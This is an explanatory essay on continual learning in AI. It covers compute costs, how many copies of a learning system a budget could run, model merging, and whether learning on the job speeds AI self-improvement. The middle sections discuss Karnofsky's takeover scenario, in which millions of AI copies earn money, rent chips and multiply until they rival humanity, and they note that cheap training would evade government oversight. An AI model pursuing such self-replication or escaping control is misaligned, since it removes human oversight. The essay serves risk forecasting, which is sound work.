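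Recommendation models are easier to update than language models in one respect, because learning about one user mostly changes that user's own embedding and does little damage to what the model has learned about others. The sparse memory that Lin and colleagues added to a language model works similarly. Recommendation models also need more frequent updates than coding models, because people's interests change from minute to minute and old lessons lose their value. Monolith deletes embeddings that haven't been used for a while. A lesson about how to fix a database error stays useful for years, so there is less urgency to train a coding model on it.

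Meta's 2022 paper *Sustainable AI*, by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, reports the carbon emissions from training and inference for six large models. For the five recommendation models, training and inference produced roughly equal emissions. Training here covers experiments, training on past data, and the online training that keeps updating a model from recent use. For the sixth, a language model for translation, inference produced 65% of emissions and training 35%.

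If emissions are a fair guide to computing, online training used no more computing than serving in these systems, and probably a good deal less, because the half of emissions that includes online training also covers experiments and offline training. Continual learning would then at most double the running cost. In the formula, 3fk would be at most 1, meaning the model trains on no more than a third of what it processes. The comparison is loose because the 6N and 2N rules describe language models, while much of the work in recommendation models is looking up embeddings.

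Meta's electricity figures include the energy used to store and move data, which the FLOP formula leaves out. For one recommendation model, storing and moving data took 31% of the energy, experiments and training took 29%, and inference took 40%. Data handling should be a much smaller share for a language model, which does far more arithmetic on each piece of data. Across all of Meta's AI systems, experiments used about 10% of power capacity, training 20% and inference 70%. These figures predate ChatGPT and measure energy rather than money, so they are a poor guide to how a language-model company divides its budget now. Anthropic's 2026 accounts, for example, show more spending on experiments and training than on inference.

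### Does learning from use favour the leading companies?

Patel made several predictions on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about how continual learning would change the AI business. The first is that the leading model would pull ahead faster. It would attract the most users and the hardest work, feedback from those users would improve it, and the improvement would attract more users.

Cursor's experience supports the first step of this argument, since its updates need large batches of reactions that a small company couldn't collect. But additional users help less as a company grows, because random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples. Having ten times as many users reduces the noise only about threefold. Live feedback also didn't put Cursor ahead of all its competitors. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer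 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 67. Composer cost 44 cents per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

The company that gains from the feedback also may not be the one that trained the original model. Cursor sold access to other companies' models for years, and its software records whether users keep an edit. When it built its own model, it started from one that Moonshot AI had released for free. A model developer that reaches customers through another company's product may see their requests but not learn how the work turned out.

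Patel also expects companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If deployment were the main source of learning, a competitor that released immediately would have four extra months of it, or nearly 600 cycles at Cursor's pace. Anthropic could avoid part of that loss by learning from its own staff, who were already using Mythos for real work. There is also a limit to how early a company can release a model, because, as Cassano notes, it has to be good before people will use it. Cursor built on an existing base model to get a product to users quickly, but Cassano said this was to be useful sooner, not to get feedback before competitors.

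Patel also predicts customer lock-in. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and easily finish it with Claude Code. But Patel argues that once a model has learned a company's work over many months, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the provider could charge much higher prices.

This prediction depends on each customer's model learning separately. Cursor pools its updates to Composer, so a customer who joins today gets the same weights as one who has supplied feedback for a year. A customer who leaves gives up a better product, but loses nothing unique to them. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be closer to what Patel describes. Customers who store what the model learns as text could still take it to another provider. The prediction is therefore plausible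 for private weights and adapters, but Cursor's published results don't test it.

Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, or to refuse their best models to those who don't. A rough calculation shows why a subsidy could make sense. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour spent a minute judging an edit, that judgement would cost $1, more than twice the 44 cents that an average task in the index cost with Composer 2.5. Automatic records of whether edits survived are much noisier, so each is worth less than a careful judgement, but the company gets millions of them.

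There is little evidence of such subsidies. Cursor doubled the amount of Composer 2.5 that subscribers could use in its first week, according to The Indian Express, but companies often do this to promote a new product. Cursor's individual plans start at $20 a month, and it trains on the reactions of the people who pay for them. A company that already gets training data from paying customers has little reason to offer a discount until a competitor does.

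## Estimating how many copies of a learning system a budget can run

Cursor keeps improving one set of weights for all its users. A self-improving AI might run as millions of copies that all keep learning, and the compute needed for that learning would help determine how many copies a given stock of chips could run.

### The objection to Karnofsky's estimate

Karnofsky calculated that the computation used to train the first human-level AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. A reader of his essay asked online what would happen if the developer rented its computers and spent 99% of its budget on training. The remaining 1% would run only about 3 million copies for a year.

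Another reader pointed out that running a model might not stay much cheaper than training it if the model kept training while people used it, which hardly any models do. A self-improving system might continue to incur a large fraction of its training cost. The same reader added that this expense might last only a short time and wouldn't make the system any less dangerous.

Karnofsky accepted that the first such model might use up all of its developer's resources. But someone who had raised money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once it worked. Computing also keeps getting more efficient, so before long somebody would have twice the resources that training required.

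Karnofsky's second point looks stronger now than when he made it. His numbers came from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox compared forecasts of AI progress with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra's report had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The first point is less certain, because 10^30 FLOP costs about $1.4 trillion at the speed and rental price of DeepSeek's chips, and few projects could raise that much twice.

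Karnofsky's reply covers the size of the budget but not the cost of running each copy. If learning made each copy 100 times as expensive to run, a developer would need 100 times the budget to run 317 million of them.

### Three ways for the copies to learn

With pooled learning, the system pays for a lesson once, however many copies use it. If learning takes a share g of the year's computation, the number of copies is

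(1 − g) × 317 million.

If each copy processes 20 tokens a second, Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP per second for each copy implies a model with 2.5 trillion active parameters, and training once on a token takes 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP. Using 1% of the budget, or 10^28 FLOP, for training would reduce the number of copies from 317 million to 314 million. That would be enough compute to train once on about 670 trillion tokens. In the earlier example, learning a text thoroughly, by rewriting it and training on it repeatedly, took 105 times as much compute as reading it. With that method, 1% of the budget would be enough for about 19 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

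Even if pooled learning cost half as much per year as the original training, the budget would still pay for running 158 million copies. The number would fall to 3 million only if learning took 99% of the budget.

Pooling saves computation only when the system learns from a small part of what its copies do. If the shared model trained on every token its copies read and wrote, learning would take three times as much computation as running them, the same as if they learned separately. The saving therefore depends on how many different lessons the copies come across. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new.

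Pooled learning can be cheap even if the copies' lessons never overlap. If every copy found a million tokens a year worth learning thoroughly, out of the 630 million it processed, learning would add 17% to the running cost, and the budget would pay for 272 million copies.

With separate learning, the cost of learning grows with the number of copies. A copy that trains once on every token needs 8N operations per token instead of 2N, so

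317 million ÷ 4 = 79 million copies.

This assumes that serving costs no more than before, which requires several thousand copies to share each set of weights to fill a batch. Adapters happen to give the same total, about 4, because serving many different adapters roughly doubles the cost of running the copies, from 1 to 2, and learning once from everything adds another 2.

In the third arrangement, every copy has a full set of private weights and runs alone. Serving then costs about 100 times as much, and learning adds 3, so

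317 million ÷ 103 = 3.1 million copies.

Learning accounts for only 3% of that cost. The number falls so far because the copies can no longer share a batch.

The table varies these assumptions. The last column assumes a chip that rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a fixed-weight copy needs a quarter of a chip.

| How the copies learn | Cost compared with fixed weights | Copies for a year | Chip rent per copy per hour |
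|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 1 | 317 million | $0.50 |
| Pooled, using 1% of the budget | 1.01 | 314 million | $0.51 |
| Separately, learning thoroughly from 1% of tokens | 2.05 | 155 million | $1.03 |
| Separately, with one pass over every token | 4 | 79 million | $2 |
| Separately, learning thoroughly from every token | 106 | 3 million | $53 |
| Alone on private weights, with a 58-fold serving penalty | 61 | 5.2 million | $31 |
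| Alone on private weights, with a 100-fold serving penalty | 103 | 3.1 million | $52 |

The 58-fold penalty is for copies that read and write in the same proportions as DeepSeek's users did.

Memory gives a separate check on the last row's estimate of 3.1 million copies. A developer would need about 79 million such chips to perform 10^30 FLOP in a year. At one byte per weight, 2.5 trillion weights fill about 31 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so the hardware could hold about 2.5 million private copies at once. That is close to the estimate, but it assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token. If the model were as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, which stores 18 weights for every one it uses per token, only about 140,000 copies would fit.

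All these figures also depend on how much computation a copy needs to work at a human level. Another reader thought Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if the first human-level AI was as expensive to run as OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting. If each copy had to process ten times as many tokens to do the same work, the three estimates would fall to about 31 million, 8 million and 300,000.

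### What a smaller population could do

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky wrote that several hundred million copies would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google more than 1,000 times, and the US armed forces, including reserves, more than 100 times. A hundredth as many copies, or three million workers, would still be over ten times the staff of either company and about as many people as the armed forces have. But they would start at about 0.06% of the world's working-age population instead of 6%, so they would have much further to grow before they rivalled humanity in numbers, which is the danger Karnofsky described.

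The cost of each copy also affects how fast the population could grow. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies, until there were billions. At 50 cents or $2 an hour, almost any human-level worker would earn far more than its chips cost. At $52 an hour, a copy doing the work of a $60-an-hour programmer would have only $8 an hour left to spend on growth, and a copy doing work that pays less than $52 would lose money. Private weights could therefore reduce the number of copies at the start and slow the growth Karnofsky expected.

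His other route to growth was research into using computing power more efficiently, which could lower the penalty itself. A system in this position would also have a strong reason to switch from private weights to pooled learning, because it could then run about 100 times as many copies on the same chips.

### A system that learns as efficiently as a person

Karnofsky's number is so large partly because the AI in his example learns very inefficiently. At 20 tokens a second, its training data would amount to about 106 million years of experience. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as processing it, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year. An AI that needed less experience would take less computation to train, and that computation could run fewer copies.

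A person needs about 30 years. Cotra's report includes a "lifetime anchor", which assumes that training a transformative AI would take about as much computation as a brain performs while its owner grows up. She uses 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for the time from infancy to peak productivity. That gives 10^24 FLOP. If running the finished system also takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the training budget buys

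10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 copy-years.

Nobody knows the brain's speed, but it cancels out of this estimate. According to a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, but there is up to a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10^21. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts 30 years of human learning at between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. With any of these figures, the answer is about 30 copy-years, provided that the AI uses as much computation per second when it works as when it learns.

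Training a system that meets that condition would cost money continually, as the objection says, but the cost of running the system would already include it. Similarly, a person has no separate training phase, and the estimate for the brain already covers both thinking and learning.

Cotra doubted that AI would learn this efficiently. She pointed out that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. So she multiplied the requirement by about 1,000. According to Epoch AI, her final median for this anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, and she gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

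The number of copy-years varies enormously with these assumptions.

| How much training the AI needs | Training FLOP | FLOP per second to run a copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | 10^15 | 32 |
| 1,000 times as much | 10^27 | 10^15 | 32,000 |
| Cotra's final median for the lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 10^15 | 320,000 |
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
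| Cotra's median for a network that learns like current ones, with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 10^16 | 317 million |

Cotra's other main objection to the lifetime anchor was that if so little computation were enough, companies could already have trained a transformative AI for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, replies that companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He thinks the human cortex proves that a much more efficient learning algorithm exists, and he doesn't expect language models to turn into it.

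Byrnes's estimates are lower than Cotra's. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he concludes that one gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He has since guessed that training one from scratch would take 1,000 times less computation than language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a copy ran on 10^14 FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed, that much computation would run one copy for only about six years.

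### Why a budget of 30 copy-years can still be dangerous

These numbers are small because training is cheap, and a developer could still run many copies. At the chip speed and rent used above, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, and a copy that runs on 10^15 FLOP per second costs $5 an hour. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which could have run about 270,000 such copies for those six months. With 10^30 FLOP, a developer could run 32 million copies for a year.

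The developer also has to train the system only once and can then copy the finished weights, so every copy starts with all 32 years of learning. That makes the system valuable even if running each copy costs as much per second as training did.

Cheap training also makes the system harder to control. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train one, and governments that watched only the largest data centres would miss most of them. He also expects that the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. The supply of available chips would then limit how many copies could run, and the original training budget would be almost useless for estimating that number.

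How well these copies could learn separately depends on how much memory each one needs. Byrnes argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, so one 80-gigabyte chip could hold separate weights for six copies. If each synapse needed one byte, each copy's weights would take up 100 terabytes, which would require 1,250 chips and cost $2,500 an hour. Giving a copy its own weights would then be practical only for very valuable work, and most copies would have to share weights.

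Building the first system may also require copies to combine what they learn. A thousand chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. To use that many chips, the developer would have to run the system at 400 times human speed, or divide the 32 years of experience among many copies and merge the results.

### Can lessons from many copies be merged?

Byrnes once imagined ten identical copies of an AI that resembles an 8-year-old's brain. Each spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking show, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether the developer could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten activities in turn.

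Ordinary training already combines what many copies learn, but over very short periods. Many chips start with the same weights, calculate changes from different data, and apply the average of those changes. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 player this way, on batches of millions of experiences. The copies never get far apart because they do this at every step. Combining them is harder when they have learned separately for days or months. Some learning also has to happen in order. Byrnes notes that a student has to learn multiplication before advanced algebra, so 32 copies with one year of experience each wouldn't necessarily match one adult with 32 years of experience.

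The simplest way to merge trained models is to work with their changes. If W is the starting set of weights and v₁ to vₖ are the changes that k copies made to it, then

merged weights = W + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) ÷ k.

Merging takes almost no computation compared with training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than one copy. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, points out that running all the models and averaging their predictions would multiply the computation needed for inference. Merging can work because models trained from the same starting point tend to stay in a connected region of good solutions, so points between two such models are often good too.

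The most encouraging evidence comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained nine specialists from the same base model, in subjects such as algebra, biology and programming, and repeated this for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In total they tested 10,866 merged models. Merging came close to training one model on all the subjects together, while using a negligible amount of chip time, and it worked better with larger models. On average, the error followed the rule

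error = floor + A ÷ (k + b),

where k is the number of merged models, b is a small correction, and both the floor and A depend on the size of the model. Each specialist's changes are partly noise, and averaging cancels more of the noise as k rises. Most of the gain came from the first five or six models. If b is close to zero, merging six removes 83% of the error that merging can remove, and adding millions more removes the other 17%.

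The rule is based on at most nine models, so applying it to millions of copies is a guess. The rule also doesn't capture well how averaging weakens a lesson that only one copy learned. If 1,000 AI bookkeepers learn separately and only one finds out about the bakery's flour supplier, averaging shrinks that change to a thousandth of its size, and the lesson will probably disappear. Averaging works much better for copies that learned the same skill from different examples than for copies that each learned something unique.

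The developer could instead add the changes at full strength, but the changes are then more likely to interfere with one another. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested this and five other methods on models not prepared for merging. For each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they took 12 versions that other people had trained and published, merged random selections of 2 to 12, and ran the results on 16 benchmarks. Only the simplest method, which adds the changes, reliably beat the base model, and the gain was generally below 1%. More elaborate methods, designed to reduce interference, mostly made no noticeable difference.

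Differences in setup help reconcile the two studies. Wang and colleagues trained their specialists in the same way on clearly separate subjects, while the published versions had overlapping or even conflicting aims. Hitit and colleagues also set a harder test by requiring the merged model to be better overall than any of its parts. Copies of one AI that merge every night would be more like Wang's specialists, because they would share a starting point and a training method, while copies that spend a year in different companies would be more like the published versions.

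*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that overtraining the separate models makes them merge worse, which is another reason to merge often. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapts each specialist before merging so that it disrupts the others less. The best merged language model outperformed the specialists that went into it and beat the strongest competing method by up to 2.9%. However, this preparation requires extra training, whereas merging alone takes very little compute.

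But a developer can pool what the copies learn without merging their weights. The copies can send back records of their work, and the developer can train one model on the most useful parts, as Cursor does with Composer. This avoids the interference between separately trained weights, and the 314 million estimate already includes the cost of thorough training on a selection of text. The developer needs a good way to choose the records, because training on all of them would reduce the number of copies to 79 million.

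Of the three estimates, the one for pooled learning is the most relevant to a self-improving system in which a laboratory runs millions of copies to do its own research. The laboratory owns all the records and wants every copy to benefit from them, whereas customers may want to keep their lessons separate. Facts that matter to only one copy's project can stay in that copy's notes.

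## Estimating how continual learning changes the pace of self-improvement

Continual learning could slow or speed up AI self-improvement. If each AI researcher also uses computing power to learn, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run fewer of them. But those researchers might benefit from their discoveries without waiting months for a new model.

### Where the computing goes

A system that works on improving AI uses computation for three things. It runs copies of itself as researchers, which read, plan and write code. It runs experiments, many of which train small models to test an idea. And it trains a successor using the ideas that worked.

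Continual learning most directly changes the cost of running the AI researchers. Let m be the cost of running a learning copy divided by the cost of running a fixed-weight one. In the earlier estimates, m ranged from about 1.01 for pooled learning to 103 for copies that run alone on private weights. Each experiment costs the same as before, but a researcher that remembers old results may need to run fewer experiments.

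The effect on training successors is harder to estimate. Updates to existing weights might replace some of that training, but a new network design usually needs a new training run. Final training runs take only a minor share of what developers spend on research compute, so skipping them may save little money directly and would mainly save time.

### Does retraining slow an intelligence explosion?

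In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates how much the need to train new models would slow this acceleration. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, wrote it and describes it as a rough research note.

Davidson first uses theory to estimate N, the number of times software has to double before the pace of progress doubles. Software doubles when the same amount of computation achieves twice as much. The lower N is, the faster progress accelerates. His median estimate is 5, but he thinks N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

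If the system has to retrain, doubling the overall pace requires it to find improvements twice as fast and also train each new model in half the time. It can halve the training time by using one doubling in training efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the computation, instead of training a smarter model as it normally would. Doubling the pace then takes N + 1 doublings instead of N, so the median rises from five to six and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If N were 1, acceleration would take twice as long.

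Davidson also built a simulation that starts just after a laboratory has used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all AI research. The laboratory then uses half of its training chips to find better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. After 60 days, the continued training has used another 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Better algorithms make this training about twice as effective, so the total rises from 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29 "effective" FLOP. The AI's productivity rises in proportion, so the search for algorithms speeds up, and the better algorithms make each further FLOP of training more effective.

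In a second version, every discovery takes effect immediately, without training. The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability, though some other limit would stop real progress before that point.

| Doublings before the pace doubles (N) | 4.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months without retraining | 8 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Months with retraining, first run 100 days | 27 | 16 | 4.6 |
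| Months with retraining, first run 30 days | 16 | 10 | 3.2 |

With N = 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from about 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first training run takes 30 days. The delay is much longer than the theory predicts because the simulation starts with AI research newly automated and training still taking months, whereas in the theory developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Retraining therefore causes a longer delay if automation happens suddenly.

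### How realistic are the model's assumptions?

The theory treats research and retraining as sequential steps, although Davidson notes that in reality they overlap. Anthropic's recent schedule shows how much they overlap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A laboratory that finishes a model every month or two is closer to the 30-day case than to the 100-day one.

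The simulation's first training run also uses 10^29 FLOP, which would take about 29 million chips as fast as DeepSeek's to finish in 100 days. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the first fully automated researcher needs no more training than that, long training runs may not be much of an obstacle.

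The starting speed has the opposite effect. With N = 3, software initially doubles every 35 days. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability currently falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Even a tenfold yearly fall means software doubles only every 3.6 months. Starting at that rate, the version without retraining would take about 15 months instead of 5.

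The even split between research and training is also a simplification. Early training adds little because the original run was so large, and after 60 days each FLOP of training is worth four times as much as at the start. A laboratory might therefore do better to put more into research first and train later. But its researchers would improve more slowly in the meantime, so the best schedule isn't obvious.

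The split also affects the comparison between the two versions. Davidson starts both at the same speed, even though the version without retraining has twice as many chips for research. If that version also started twice as fast, it would take about 2.5 months instead of 5, and the slowdown from retraining would look about twice as large.

### When learning on the job beats retraining

Davidson doesn't compare retraining with continual learning, but a simple extension of his results can. Suppose a continually learning system puts each discovery to use at once, as in the version without retraining, but each researcher costs m times as much to run. With the same chips, the laboratory can run 1/m as many researchers. If research speed is proportional to the number of researchers, the explosion takes m times as long:

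time with continual learning = 5m months.

Retraining takes 16 months, so continual learning is faster only if 5m < 16, or m < 3.2. If the first training run takes 30 days, m must be below 2. Giving the learning system the faster start would double these limits to 6.4 and 4.

In the formula m = 1 + 3fk, f is the share of tokens the system learns from and k is the number of training passes. A limit of 3.2 on m means fk has to stay below 0.73. With 30-day runs, fk has to stay below a third. The table uses the earlier multipliers and the original starting speed.

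| How the researchers learn | m | Months | Extra productivity needed to match 16 months | Extra productivity needed to match 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, using 1% of the budget | 1.01 | 5 | None | None |
| Two passes over a tenth of tokens | 1.6 | 8 | None | None |
| Separately, learning thoroughly from 1% of tokens | 2.05 | 10 | None | 3% |
| One pass over every token | 4 | 20 | 25% | 100% |
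| Alone on private weights | 103 | 515 | 32 times as much | 52 times as much |

The last two columns account for researchers becoming more productive as they learn. If experience makes each one q times as productive, the time falls to 5m/q. A system that learns once from everything would need q = 1.25 to match retraining with a 100-day first run. That seems achievable, since a human researcher who has spent a year on a project is often more than 25% more productive than a newcomer. Private weights would need q = 32, and experience alone is unlikely to make a researcher 32 times as productive as an otherwise identical copy.

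The comparison favors continual learning in one way. Davidson meant the 5-month version to cover changes such as better prompts, better tools, more efficient inference and perhaps fine-tuning. But some discoveries, like a better way to pre-train, would improve a system mainly through extensive further training. The 16-month version also already resembles continual learning, because the laboratory keeps adding to one cumulative training run, whereas in a version built by another researcher, Ege Erdil, every new model starts from scratch. So a learning system gets the full advantage only if small updates can replace the training that uses half the chips in the simulation.

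The scenario *AI 2027* describes such a system. In it, a company trains a model called Agent-2 almost continuously, updating its weights every day on data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress. All its copies share the new weights, so they pool what they learn, and m could stay close to 1 if the company selects the training data carefully. The scenario illustrates how such a system could work, but it is fiction and provides no measurement of what a daily update would teach the model.

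### Improving AI with fixed weights

A system can also improve AI while the weights of its AI researchers stay fixed. The researchers then cost no more to run (m = 1), and some of their findings take effect immediately. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed study improvement as measured by a fixed outside test, such as a program that checks the answer.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, software tests each change, and the best versions become the starting point for the next proposals. In 2025 Google said that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, and had found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These gains are worth a lot at Google's scale, but doubling efficiency takes about 70 improvements of 1%.

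The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, which consists of the tools and instructions around a fixed language model. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. This required no model training, but the fixed model's abilities limit how much the agent can gain from better tools.

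METR (2026) warned that contributions like those from AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report successes. So METR ran its own test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*, 2026). Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that fail.

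Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, which would have cost roughly $3,750 in human work. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become better value than the AI, and its estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable but that many weren't very original.

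Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster, and its results are much more impressive than METR's. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026). Different starting points probably explain most of the gap between Anthropic's results and METR's, because METR's agents had to improve code that volunteers had been refining for almost two years. A self-improving system would soon face the same difficulty, since it would have to improve on its own best work.

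AI can also do some research that involves training other models. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tasked AI agents with reducing ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Like AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents succeeded on problems where progress was easy to measure.

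All these loops are alternatives to continual learning. If a laboratory can store a discovery in code, every copy of the model can use it immediately without changing its weights. Weight updates are worth paying for when the improvement can't be written down as code or notes. For example, TTT-Discover needed them to beat the best human-written chip program.

### Has AI already sped up AI research?

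The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

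METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone makes progress around 1.8 times as fast. The estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster.

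The result surprised some experts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

A good rival explanation is that reasoning models improve faster than earlier models did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that their trend was two to three times as steep. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger on the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, that training could explain both speedups.

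METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since, so the timing of the first change doesn't show what was driving progress by October 2026. But an outsider who sees only the benchmark scores has little reason to choose 80% over, say, 40%.

OpenAI's data have a similar problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

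OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user likewise argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power. This fits the data in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

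Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scored 142.5. The scores differed because reinforcement learning had improved o1 in ways that loss doesn't measure. Kaplan gave this as a reason not to rely on loss alone when he published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

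Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing and investment. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He gave no figure, so the October measurements are better evidence, unless something changed in the weeks between.

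*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that the company's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* would predict. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right. AI may be improving twice as fast on work that is easy to check while progress on the messier parts of research lags.

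### Why a tenfold gain in productivity isn't tenfold progress

Anthropic's staff say that AI helps them far more than the overall pace suggests. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

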